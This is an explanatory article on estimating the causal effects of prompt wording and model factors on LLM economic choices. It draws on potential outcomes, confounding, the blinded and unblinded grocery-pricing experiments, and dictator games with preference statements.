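# What causes a language model's economic choices: causal inference on prompt and model factors

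## What it means for a prompt to cause a choice

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers use LLMs in place of participants in surveys and laboratory experiments, and companies build agents on them that shop, negotiate or invest for users. In both uses, the model receives a text, called the prompt, and returns an economic choice. Causal inference on these choices means estimating how a choice would have differed if one thing had been different, for example if the prompt had lacked a sentence about fairness, or if the same prompt had gone to another model. Prompt factors are anything in the prompt that an experimenter can change, and model factors are properties of the model itself, such as its size or training.

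### From prompt to choice

Given a prompt, an LLM assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) describes how these probabilities arise. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Human evaluators then rate its answers, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. When a prompt ends by asking for "Left" or "Right", the choice amounts to a draw between the two words, with odds that depend on all the text before it.

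A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives option k a raw score z_k, its probability at temperature T is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The same prompt can produce different choices on two occasions when the temperature is above zero, so a prompt determines the probability of choosing each option. A prompt factor has an effect when it changes that probability. The probability also depends on the temperature. If a model picks "Left" 80% of the time at temperature 1, the same option scores give 94% at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model in principle always picks the option with the highest score.

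Three kinds of task recur in this research. In a dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide money between two players. In an example from Horton and colleagues, player B chooses between "Left", where A gets 400 and B gets 600, and "Right", where A gets 700 and B gets 300. In a lottery task, the model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble, or gives the sure amount it would accept instead of the gamble. A portfolio task extends this to dividing savings between safer and riskier assets. In a purchase task, the model picks one product from a list with prices, ratings and other features.

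### Potential outcomes and the average effect

In one example, users ask a model to divide sums of money between two parties. The model decides alone, as in a dictator game, and the outcome is whether it splits the money equally. The prompt factor is a preference statement, which is a sentence that tells the model what to care about. Here the sentence is "You only care about fairness between players", which Horton and colleagues used in their dictator games.

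Each task i then has two potential outcomes. Y_i(1) is the model's answer if the prompt contains the sentence, and Y_i(0) is its answer if the prompt lacks it, with 1 standing for an equal split and 0 for any other division. The effect of the sentence on that task is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Rubin (2005), in *Causal inference using potential outcomes*, defines causal effects in just this way, as comparisons of potential outcomes under different treatments on a common set of units. Here the units are the tasks. Because a model's answer is a random draw, it is more useful to compare probabilities. Write p_i(1) for the chance of an equal split on task i with the sentence and p_i(0) for the chance without it. The average treatment effect over n tasks is

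τ = (1/n) Σ_i [p_i(1) − p_i(0)].

If the sentence raised the chance of an equal split from 80% to 90% in half of the tasks and from 20% to 40% in the other half, τ would be 15 percentage points. With a different mix of tasks, τ would differ even for the same model.

### Why usage logs can mislead

Now suppose an analyst has only a log of 1,000 past requests, not an experiment. The numbers in this example are invented. Half the requests concern family matters, such as an inheritance, and half concern business matters. Whatever else the prompt contains, the model splits the money equally in 80% of family requests and 20% of business requests. The fairness sentence therefore has no effect, but users include it in 90% of family prompts and only 10% of business prompts.

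| Equal splits | With the sentence | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Family tasks | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Business tasks | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| All tasks | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The 48-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the kind of task, but an analyst who reads only that row may conclude that the sentence makes the model much fairer. Task type is a confounder because it varies with the sentence and also affects the choice. Confounding can also exaggerate a real effect. If the sentence did have the 15-point effect described above, the gap in the same log would be 59 points (85% against 26%).

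Randomization removes the problem. The analyst tosses a coin for each request and adds the sentence on heads. Each group then gets about 250 family tasks and 250 business tasks, the rate of equal splits is about 50% in both, and any difference is due to chance. Comparing family tasks only with family tasks would also have given the right answer here, but only because the log included the task type, which was the only other factor that mattered. Real requests also differ in length, language, tone and the sums at stake. A coin toss balances all such differences on average, whether or not they were recorded.

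Medical data can mislead in the same way. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes 700 kidney-stone patients, for whom open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Large stones were harder to treat, and doctors had used open surgery on 77% of them but only 24% of the small ones, which lowered its overall success rate.

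How treatment is assigned can reverse the sign of an apparent effect. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor", who knows the treatment's effect on each patient and treats only those it will not harm, produces a difference of +2.17 between treated and untreated patients. A "clueless doctor", who tosses a coin, produces a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect. Experienced LLM users may somewhat resemble the perfect doctor, since they keep the phrases that seemed to work on their kind of task and drop the others. Their logs would then mix the effect of a phrase with their skill in choosing when to use it.

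### What is easier than with people

A researcher can observe only one of a human participant's two potential outcomes. Asking the same person twice does not solve this. Ding's textbook gives the example of someone whose headache persists without aspirin and later goes away after taking it. The headache might have gone away anyway, so the person before and the person after are two different experimental units.

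With an LLM, researchers can come much closer to testing the same unit twice. Horton and colleagues point out that their simulated agents have no memory of earlier decisions unless the researcher supplies it. They used this in a study of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever option a question presents as the current arrangement. Each of 24 simulated agents divided a road-safety budget four times, with a different option as the status quo each time. Human participants who saw all four versions would probably have noticed what the experimenters were varying.

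In the running example, a researcher can send one inheritance task to the model 100 times with the fairness sentence and 100 times without it. The difference in the share of equal splits estimates p_i(1) − p_i(0) for that single task, which no experiment on people can do. Both groups contain the same task, so task type cannot confound the comparison. (How much evidence a set of repeated calls amounts to is a separate statistical matter.)

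Each call has to start a new conversation. If the researcher adds the fairness sentence in the same conversation, after the model has divided the money, the earlier answer is part of the new prompt. The researcher is then comparing a first request with a follow-up request, and this comparison has the same defect as the aspirin story.

### Does this make potential outcomes unnecessary?

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) go further, writing that their analysis "does not need to rely on the potential outcomes framework" because a simulated respondent can answer both with and without a given piece of information. The three Bank of England economists gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the age, income, housing and other attributes of real survey respondents and asked it how much prices had risen. Some prompts also contained recent figures, such as food inflation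 of 17% and energy inflation of 88%. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in prices, so it did not include these figures.

They are right about the missing data. But they define the effect for each respondent as the model's output under treatment minus its output without treatment, then average these differences over respondents. This compares potential outcomes on a common set of units, which is Rubin's definition. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) explicitly uses potential outcomes to study polite prompts. It classifies each prompt as polite or not, constructs the opposite version, sends both to GPT-4-Turbo and compares the lengths of the responses.

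Even when both outcomes are available, the framework depends on an assumption that Ding's textbook calls consistency, meaning that a treatment has no other versions that matter for the outcome. Running a model twice does not make this assumption any more likely to hold, and the inflation study contains good examples of the problem.

The meaning of an effect depends on what changed between the two prompts. Anesti and colleagues allow two kinds of "no treatment" prompt. One omits the price figures altogether, and the other gives reference values such as historical averages (2.4% for food and 4.2% for energy). Comparing against the first measures the effect of adding price information, while comparing against the second measures the effect of high prices relative to normal ones. Compared with prompts that described only the respondent, prompts with the price figures raised the average answer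 from 2.68% to 9.39%, an effect of 6.71 points. But the baseline prompts lacked the whole passage containing the figures, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to the numbers alone.

The effect of changing one part of a prompt also depends on the rest of the prompt. High energy inflation added 1.74 points to the answer when the other price figures were neutral, and 2.79 points on average across the possible combinations of high and neutral values for the other prices. Both numbers are correct measures of the effect of energy inflation, under different readings of "all else equal".

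Wording is a further source of ambiguity. The inflation prompts shuffled the order of the answer options but otherwise followed one template. In the running example, an analyst might record "You only care about fairness between players" and "Please be fair to both sides" as the same treatment, though their effects may differ. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed 14.1%. They note that such tests estimate an average effect over the particular wordings used, not the effect of the underlying variable itself.

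An effect is specific to a model and its settings. The 6.71-point effect was measured at temperature 1.5, and at temperature zero it was 7.58 points. Anesti and colleagues also asked a series of GPT models the question without price figures, and found that the average answer rose by about 3 points for each later year of release. They suspect that later training exposed the models to news of the inflation surge, even when the official cut-off date was the same. This drift concerns only the untreated outcome, so the treatment effect would be the same in every version only if the treated answers had drifted equally. They also warn that results for one model may not carry over to others.

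A fuller statement of the average effect therefore has to carry these choices with it:

τ(m, T, W) = average over tasks i and wordings w in W of [p_i(1, w) − p_i(0, w)], for model m at temperature T.

Here W is the set of prompt pairs that the researcher wrote, each with its own version of the treatment and its own control. Repeated calls to the model give good estimates of both probabilities. The researcher still has to decide which tasks, wordings, controls and models the average should cover, and can state that decision in terms of potential outcomes.

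### Learning about models and learning about people

Researchers can use the same experiments to find out how the model itself chooses or to predict how people will. The model's own choices matter to anyone who lets an agent spend money. Horton and colleagues aim to predict people, and describe the study of LLMs as subjects in their own right as a separate, valuable line of research. The main subject here is how models themselves choose.

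An estimate of how a prompt changes a model's answers can be sound and still be useless for predicting what people believe. In the inflation study, at temperature 1.5, the model's average answer came within a point of the average among real respondents, but the correlation between the model's answers and those of individual respondents was about zero. After adjustment for other attributes, people aged 45 to 54 reported inflation almost 4 points higher than people aged 16 to 24 did, while the model's answers for the older group were about 1 point lower. That 1-point difference may be a good estimate of how GPT-3.5-turbo responds to a stated age, but it has the wrong sign as a forecast of what older people believe.

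### Two senses of "endowment"

In economics, an endowment is the money or goods a person has before making any choice. The literature on simulated agents uses the word more loosely, for anything the experimenter assigns. Horton and colleagues use it both ways. In their lottery tasks, they endow each agent with $50, just enough to cover the largest possible loss. In their road-safety study, they endow agents with beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety, and elsewhere with political views such as "You are a socialist".

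Giving an agent fifty dollars and assigning it a belief are different treatments, though both can be called endowments. The money changes what the agent stands to gain or lose, while the belief changes the description of the agent but not the payoffs. A report that "endowments affect choices" could therefore mean that a model takes more risk when it has more money to lose, or that it follows instructions about whom to imitate. Each use of the word should specify whether it means a monetary endowment or assigned views or preferences.

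## When changing a prompt does not isolate one factor

A researcher who wants to know how price affects a simulated shopper usually writes a prompt template and changes only the price in it. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this procedure does not hold everything else constant. The prompt leaves out most of the situation, such as the kind of shop, the prices of rival brands and what the customer paid last time, and the model can fill in these details differently at different prices.

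### The grocery experiment

Gui and Toubia, who first circulated their argument in 2023, took one top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories and noted its regular price on Walmart's website. They tested 11 prices per product, from zero to 200% of the regular price in steps of 20%. For a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, regularly $8.26, they tested prices from $0 to $16.52. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the simulated shopper and sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 for each combination of product and price.

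In one set of prompts, the model played a grocery store customer, was given a product's current price and filled in a blank. The blank was either the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a similar product from another brand, or the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. These are sensible guesses about ordinary shops, since expensive brands are often sold alongside other expensive brands and shops mark down food that is about to expire. But an experimenter's choice of current price cannot change what the customer paid last time.

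In another prompt, the model had to choose between "purchase" and "not purchase". Gui and Toubia gave the same choice to a representative sample of about 1,000 people in the US, who each saw all 40 products at randomly drawn prices. The share of people willing to buy fell as the price rose, but the model's purchases became more common over the lower part of the price range and less common after that. This inverted U remained when the researchers dropped the price of zero, which is probably rare in training data.

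The link between the two results is an inference. The model filled in blanks when a prompt included them, but the purchase prompt had none, and the study did not test whether the model made the same assumptions there. If the model took a low price as a sign of stale stock, that would explain why demand first rises, though other explanations are possible. People in the human survey, who saw 40 products at prices from nothing to double, may well have noticed that the prices were arbitrary, whereas each call to the model contained a single price. The survey also measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they do buy.

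### Setting a price and observing a price

"Would you buy this at $10?" can refer to a shop where the price happens to be $10 or to one where someone has just set it to $10. Gui and Toubia write the first as P(Y|D), the probability of a purchase Y given an observed price D. They write the second as P(Y|do(D)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an outside intervention.

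The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose a soft drink costs $8 on half of all days and $10 on the other half, and shoppers buy more of it when rival brands are expensive. Because the same costs push up all prices, rivals are expensive on 90% of the $10 days but only 10% of the $8 days.

| Purchase rate | At $8 | At $10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals are cheap | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
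| When rivals are expensive | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| In the sales records | 44% | 56% | +12 points |
| When an experimenter sets the price | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

In the sales records, demand seems to rise with the price. An experimenter who sets the price by coin toss breaks its link with rival prices and finds the true fall of 20 points. Gui and Toubia describe the general case with a linear equation, Y = β_M D + U, where β_M is the causal effect of price through realistic mechanisms M and U stands for everything else that affects purchases. The slope that appears in the data is

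β_M + Cov(U, D) / Var(D).

In the example, β_M is −20 percentage points for a $2 rise. The second term is +32 points, because expensive rivals become 80 points more likely and raise the purchase rate by 40 points when present (0.8 × 40 = 32). The two terms sum to the +12 points in the records.

Text about ordinary markets mostly describes prices that move together. If a model fills in competitors' prices to match the stated price, its answers will resemble records from those markets, even though the experimenter chose the stated price independently of everything else.

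### Why a better model would not remove the ambiguity

Gui and Toubia turn this into a general claim about prompts. They treat a model as a function f that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over answers. A prompting strategy s is a rule that turns each question the researcher has in mind into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers become the same prompt, so that s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p. No model can then answer both questions correctly, because it returns f(p) for both, and f(p) cannot equal two different correct answers.

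The standard grocery prompt is ambiguous in this sense because it is blinded, meaning that it does not reveal the experiment. The same wording can be used to ask about an observed price or a price that someone has set. Adding detail can make the prompt more ambiguous. In one example, a customer who has recently read an article about sugar and health sees Coke at $4.99 in a place with a soda tax. The experimenter might have varied the price, the article or the information about sugar content, and the prompt does not indicate which.

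The theorem is sound, but it only rules out a model that answers both questions correctly from one prompt. A model that always treated such prompts as experiments would still work for a researcher who only runs experiments. Gui and Toubia reply that training a model to do this would generalize badly. Suppose developers train it on an experiment that randomized Coca-Cola's price and left Pepsi's alone. The model might learn that Coca-Cola's price carries no information about the market, and wrongly apply this to a question about Pepsi's price, where Coca-Cola's price is an ordinary market price.

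### Adding details to the prompt

Researchers usually deal with confounding in ordinary data by controlling for other variables, and the equivalent for a prompt is to state those variables. Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 personas (descriptions of people for it to act as) for each product, with age, income, household size and similar details. They then asked each persona about each price. The resulting demand curves were closer to the human ones, but a gap remained.

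They then added to the Coca-Cola prompt that a similar product from another brand cost $8.26, which was Coca-Cola's own regular price. Demand became a step function, with all the simulated customers buying at any price up to $8.26 and none buying above it. Real shoppers differ in how much they care about a rival's price, and many never look at it. The prompt had made the rival's price artificially salient, an effect that psychologists call focalism. Part of the sharpness may also come from running the persona prompts at temperature zero, which turns a slight preference into a certain choice, although all 500 personas still switched at the same price.

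Analysts of human data do not face this difficulty because they add control variables after people have made their decisions. In a prompt, the control is part of the model's input, so it can influence the response. Gui and Toubia represent this by replacing β_M with β_M′, the effect of price through a different set of mechanisms.

Adding covariates to the prompt does not reliably reduce error. In one comparison, the error was 0.225 with 14 covariates, 0.097 with 15 and 0.193 with 30. The longest profiles included scores for thrift, patience, loss aversion, numeracy and personality. The researchers could tell which profile gave the lowest error only because they had human answers to compare with. A researcher who uses a model in place of a survey does not have those answers.

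### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia recommend unblinding, or stating in the prompt what the experimenter randomizes and over what range. An unblinded prompt no longer fits the question about an observed price. They compared blinded and unblinded prompts by mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and human data. Some of the models had been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further, which changed their weights.

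| Mean absolute error | Blinded prompt | Unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned model, irrelevant Amazon data added | 0.233 | 0.120 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error far more than unblinding did. The main evidence for unblinding is in the bottom row, where the training data also included 10,000 observations from an unrelated set of Amazon purchases. Adding these raised the blinded model's error by 0.099 but the unblinded model's by only 0.007. Gui and Toubia attribute this to the unblinded model's ability to distinguish experimental prices from ordinary ones.

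However, besides disclosing the randomization, the unblinded prompts also change the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behavior. No published version of the prompts makes only one of these changes, so the fall from 0.532 to 0.397 could come from either. For example, a model may be better at predicting the behavior of a group of customers than at imitating a single customer.

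The Amazon comparison has the same weakness. The Amazon examples and the blinded grocery examples all addressed the model as a customer. In the unblinded version, the role alone was enough to separate the two data sets, even if the sentences about random prices had no effect. The test of unblinding is therefore a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once. Four prompts would separate the two explanations by using each role, customer and expert, with and without the description of the experiment.

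Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, come closer to testing disclosure alone. They reran the demand task on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, adding an introduction to the experimental design to the baseline prompt. They report that this was enough to align the models' demand with the human benchmark. Two more complicated tasks, a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game in which players must draw conclusions from what others do, also required guidance on how to reason. Adding an introduction also makes a prompt longer and clearer in general, so the comparison still does not isolate the effect of the information about randomization.

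Unblinding can also introduce new assumptions. In the simplest version, Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the purchase rates at all 11 prices in one answer. The predicted demand curve changed when they split the experiment into two, one with prices up to and including the regular price and one with the regular price and above. The set of prices may suggest a type of shop or customer. Telling the model to disregard the set did not solve the problem, although two later OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, gave more consistent predictions.

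Some researchers give the opposite advice. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) recommends keeping simulated agents unaware of the hypothesis and design, because a model that recognizes a famous experiment may reproduce the expected result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) grants that unblinding may have improved the causal comparison, but warns that explicitly mentioning an experiment can alter the psychological process being simulated.

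For people, this danger may be smaller than researchers once feared. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the experimenters intended did not change the treatment effects. Assuming the same of models would be risky, because developers have trained them to give answers that people rate highly.

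Whether to unblind the model also depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher who wants to forecast human demand can judge unblinding by whether it improves the forecasts. A researcher who wants to know how a shopping agent responds to prices has less reason to unblind it, because in actual use nobody will tell the agent that the prices were drawn at random.

### What randomized wording identifies

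Gui and Toubia call their problem confounding, which is the right term when the question is about the shoppers they want to simulate. It differs from the confounding in a usage log, where users add a fairness sentence to some kinds of task more than others. In the grocery experiment, only the researchers' schedule determined which price went into each prompt, so the difference between the model's answers at $8.26 and $9.91 is an effect of changing those digits, for that model and template. The inverted U is a causal finding about GPT-4o-mini, but it is not the effect of price with rival prices, freshness and shopping history held fixed.

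For any prompt factor, randomizing the wording identifies the effect of that wording on that model, but the researcher can still be wrong about why it had that effect. For example, adding "You only care about fairness between players" may make equal splits more common because it states a preference for fairness, or because the word "players" suggests a laboratory game, in which equal splits are a familiar outcome. The treatment effect is the same under either explanation, so measuring it doesn't distinguish between them.

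Survey researchers know this problem from experiments on people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, separate the wording Z that a person reads from the belief D that the wording should change, the background beliefs B that it should leave alone and the response Y. Random assignment of Z identifies the average treatment effect of the wording on Y. To read this as evidence about D, the researcher needs information equivalence, meaning that the background beliefs of each person i are the same under both wordings:

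B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) for every i.

If this fails, the effect of the wording may be larger or smaller than the effect of the belief, or have the opposite sign.

In Dafoe and colleagues' main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. They also answered questions about ten background attributes, including the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. When the description was basic, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States.

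Dafoe and colleagues explain this by modelling the reader as a realistic Bayesian who knows which attributes go together in the world and updates accordingly. Gui and Toubia describe an LLM trained on ordinary text in a similar way, but the Bayesian model also qualifies their claim that experiments on people usually avoid the dilemma. Changing a price tag in a real shop leaves the neighbouring shelves as they were, whereas a survey respondent has to imagine those shelves. Gui and Toubia's own human benchmark was a survey about an imaginary grocery store.

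### Remedies from survey experiments

Dafoe and colleagues compared three ways to keep respondents' background beliefs equal. One was to tell respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country, which had little effect. (Gui and Toubia's instruction to disregard the set of prices was similarly ineffective with GPT-4o-mini.) Another was to specify details such as trade and alliances. This reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely related ones but rarely eliminated them, and large differences remained in beliefs about wealth, religion and region.

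Specifying a detail can even increase the difference in what two versions of a prompt imply about other attributes. If the scenario places the country in the Middle East, "democracy" is a stronger hint about its religion than if the country could be anywhere. Very detailed scenarios also tend to be implausible, because some combinations of attributes don't occur in reality.

An embedded natural experiment worked best. In this method, something close to chance decides the factor of interest inside the story. Respondents read that an officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the military took over, and in the other he survived and the country remained a democracy. Whether a bullet kills its target has little to do with a country's wealth or religion, so most of the background differences between the versions shrank.

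A prompt could use the same device by adding that the till had just printed a discount coupon chosen by lottery. This would disclose that the price is random without mentioning a study or changing the model's role as a customer. But a lottery can still affect other beliefs. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' examples, an experiment on childcare benefits, a firm allocated free day-care places by lottery, yet winners and losers formed different beliefs about the firm. The scenario did not give the odds, so a loser could infer that there were few places and a winner that there were many. A model might likewise draw conclusions about the shop from the size of the discount. The result would also apply only to discounts won by lottery, because a customer who wins a discount may react differently from one who finds a low price on the shelf.

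Researchers can check for such problems with placebo attributes, which are background features that the treatment should leave unchanged. According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo attribute is one that the wording might plausibly shift and that could influence the response, but that the factor of interest does not affect in reality. Two of the blanks in the grocery experiment, what the customer paid last time and when the food expires, fit this description well because today's price affects neither. The rival's price is less clear, because real competitors sometimes respond when a brand changes its price. If the researcher is studying a lasting price rise, some movement in rival prices is part of the effect.

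A manipulation check tests whether the wording changed what it was meant to change. In the nuclear weapons study, respondents reported whether they thought the country was a democracy. The assassination story changed this belief nearly as much as the plain label did, so the smaller differences on the placebo attributes did not come from a weak treatment. The check also helps estimate the size of an effect. If a label lowers support for force by 10 points overall but changes the belief of only 80% of respondents, and information equivalence holds, the effect of the belief among those respondents is 10/0.8, or 12.5 points.

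Researchers can ask an LLM placebo and check questions in separate conversations, so the questions cannot influence the choice. But as with the grocery blanks, an answer in one conversation is only indirect evidence about what shaped the choice in another.

A failed placebo test does not always overturn the conclusion, and the likely direction of the bias matters. In the nuclear weapons study, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version. The assassination story had the best balance, and its estimate was slightly larger than the others, not smaller as one would reasonably expect if imagined wealth and alliances had exaggerated the effect.

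### When the wording itself bundles several changes

In the grocery prompts, only the price changed in the text, and the model inferred the other differences. Other prompts explicitly change several things at once. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a study of culture that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese subjects and English prompts for simulated Americans. Any difference between the two groups could come from the assigned culture or from the language of the prompt.

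Researchers can separate the effects of elements that change together in a prompt by removing them one at a time. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), simulated buyers first saw a final price together with the higher original price and a notice such as "10% OFF". When they saw only the final price, their price elasticity, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price, fell to about 54% of its earlier level. A study that used only the full prompts would have attributed the whole response to price, even though it depended partly on the accompanying text.

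Another approach is to give the control prompt a harmless change of its own, as a drug trial gives the control group a placebo. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) does this to study how sellers' phrases sway shopping agents. One product carries a phrase such as "Only a few left in stock", and in some trials the other carries a neutral sentence of the same length. The study also tests one neutral sentence against another, which should give neither product an advantage. Every prompt shows both products and their prices, so the model does not have to guess the rival's price. Showing both does not distort the task, since the agent's job is to compare two products. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still treat a higher price as a sign of quality.

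A paraphrase can serve as the harmless change when the treatment replaces words rather than adding them. Yang and colleagues found that swapping gender in medical questions changed about as many answers as rewording did. For the rewording, they had a second model paraphrase each prompt, changing a similar fraction of its tokens as the swap did. They then applied this baseline to an earlier study, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

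However, the number of changed answers doesn't show the direction of the changes. If a gender swap moved 15% of answers in one direction and a paraphrase moved 15%, half in each direction, the counts would match, but only the swap would have an average effect. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of changes, and they found a small but clear gender bias this way when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

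For some treatments, no wording will isolate the intended cause. Dafoe and colleagues discuss experiments in which a welfare applicant is called either Emily or Latoya, so that readers infer her race. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker reduced the differences in what readers assumed about her work experience and criminal record, but they still had different expectations about her childhood circumstances and whether she would have another child. An embedded natural experiment is hard to imagine here, because a story can't plausibly assign race by lottery. One alternative is to define the treatment as the name itself, along with its range of associations. A name in a persona prompt raises the same difficulty, and an experiment can measure the name's effect on a model's choices without attributing that effect to race alone.

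## Experiments that assign endowments and preferences

The most direct way to change a simulated agent's choices is to write its aims or identity into the prompt. The experimenter keeps the task fixed and adds a preference statement, a political label or a short biography, all of which are endowments in a loose sense. The measured effects range from almost total to barely detectable, and much of the difference seems to depend on how close the added text comes to stating the answer.

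### The first experiments with GPT-3

John Horton's original 2023 study used GPT-3, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. He borrowed several dictator games from a 2002 experiment on people by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In each game, player B chooses between two fixed divisions of money, "Left" and "Right". Horton's prompts gave the model the role of player B, either with no further instruction or with one of three statements: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff".

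Horton compared four versions of GPT-3. Only the most capable one, text-davinci-003, changed its choices in response to the statements. With no statement, it chose the division with the larger total. The three smaller versions almost always chose "Left", whatever the statement. "Left" was never the worse option for player B, so Horton noted that he could not tell whether these models were selfish or picked whichever option came first.

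The original experiment was probably in GPT-3's training data, so Horton also asked text-davinci-003 what share of people had chosen "Left" in four of the games. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%. Since the model could not give the correct results, it is unlikely to have copied them when it played, although the training data could still have influenced its choices in subtler ways.

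### The same games on later models

For their February 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues ran six of these games on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek. Each agent received one of the three statements or none, and played each game 100 times at temperature 1. The table describes two of the games, using Charness and Rabin's names.

| | Berk29 | Berk23 |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" | A gets 400, B gets 400 | A gets 800, B gets 200 |
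| "Right" | A gets 750, B gets 400 | Both get nothing |
| Smallest gap between players | Left | Right |
| Largest total | Right | Left |
| Largest payoff for B | Equal | Left |
| People who chose "Left" | 31% | 100% |

Without a statement, Llama leaned toward the selfish option and the other three models leaned toward the option with the larger total. Each model was consistent across calls, whereas people disagreed with each other in most of the games. With a statement, all four models mostly chose the option that matched it, so the differences between them largely disappeared.

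The clearest exceptions came in Berk23. Read literally, the instruction "You only care about fairness between players" requires player B to throw away 1,000 so that both players end up with nothing. DeepSeek and Llama did not do this, and text-davinci-003 had not either. It is debatable whether the models disobeyed, because Horton and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between the two payoffs, but someone who cares about fairness could reasonably refuse to destroy the money.

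The three statements share the same opening words and differ only in the aim, so researchers can compare them with each other as well as with a prompt that has no statement. In Berk29, GPT-4o never chose "Left" when instructed to care about the total payoff and reliably chose it when instructed to care about fairness, so swapping one aim for the other had an effect of close to 100 percentage points. The total-payoff and fairness statements both contain the word "players", so any hint of a laboratory game appears in both prompts.

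Comparing a prompt that states a preference with one that doesn't can give a very different estimate. If a model already picks the larger total, telling it to maximize the total won't change its choices, so the treatment effect is zero even if the model follows the statement perfectly.

### What obedience reveals

A model that splits money equally after reading "You only care about fairness between players" has shown that it can follow an instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model favours fairness without being told to.

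Horton and colleagues would not dispute this, because they treat the ability to follow instructions as the method's main attraction. They compare their prompts to the cards that experimental economists hand to participants, which might set the cost of producing a widget at 15 tokens. Such an experiment is not evidence that the participants had a natural cost of 15 tokens. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory normally pays participants according to what is on the card, whereas the model receives no payment and only the wording of the prompt can induce it to act as if it had that cost.

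They also consider the objection that agents in a simulation only do what the researcher programmed them to do. They reply that the underlying model determines the behaviour, and the researcher can only influence it. This is a good reply for open-ended tasks, but it is weaker for a dictator game with a preference statement, where simple arithmetic usually determines the answer.

We learn more about the model from games where the statement leaves the choice open. In Berk29, player B gets 400 either way, so "You only care about your own payoff" favours neither option. Text-davinci-003 chose "Right", which gave player A an extra 350. It made the same choice without any statement, which suggests that it reverted to its default when the instruction did not determine the choice.

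The agents with no statement are therefore better evidence of a model's default, and the agents with statements show how easily an instruction overrides it. Someone deploying a negotiating agent would want to know both. The default matters whenever the user forgets to specify an aim, which is probably often.

### Mixing agents to predict people

Horton and colleagues use this obedience to build a better simulation of people. The human participants disagreed with each other, so no single type of agent can reproduce their choices, but a mixture might. For each model, the researchers recorded how often each type of agent chose "Left" in game g. They then found the weights that minimize the squared error

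Σ_g (w_E v_E,g + w_I v_I,g + w_S v_S,g − h_g)².

Here v is the share of agents of a given type that chose "Left", h is the share of people who did, and E, I and S stand for the total-payoff, fairness and own-payoff agents. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% total-payoff agents, 10% fairness agents and 53% own-payoff agents. This mixture predicts that about 90% of people will choose "Left" in Berk23, because only the fairness agents have a reason to choose "Right", but everyone chose "Left". For the other three models, the best mixture had no fairness agents.

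The researchers then tested the mixtures on two-stage games from the same 2002 study, in which player A either takes a fixed division or lets player B choose between two others. In these games, a stated preference no longer determines every answer. In one, a selfish player A can take a guaranteed 500 or let B decide whether A gets 800 or nothing, so the right choice depends on what A expects B to do.

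Across the four models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 for agents with no statement to 0.094 for the mixtures. The root-mean-square error in the predicted share of "Left" choices therefore fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31. This is a real improvement, but the error is still large.

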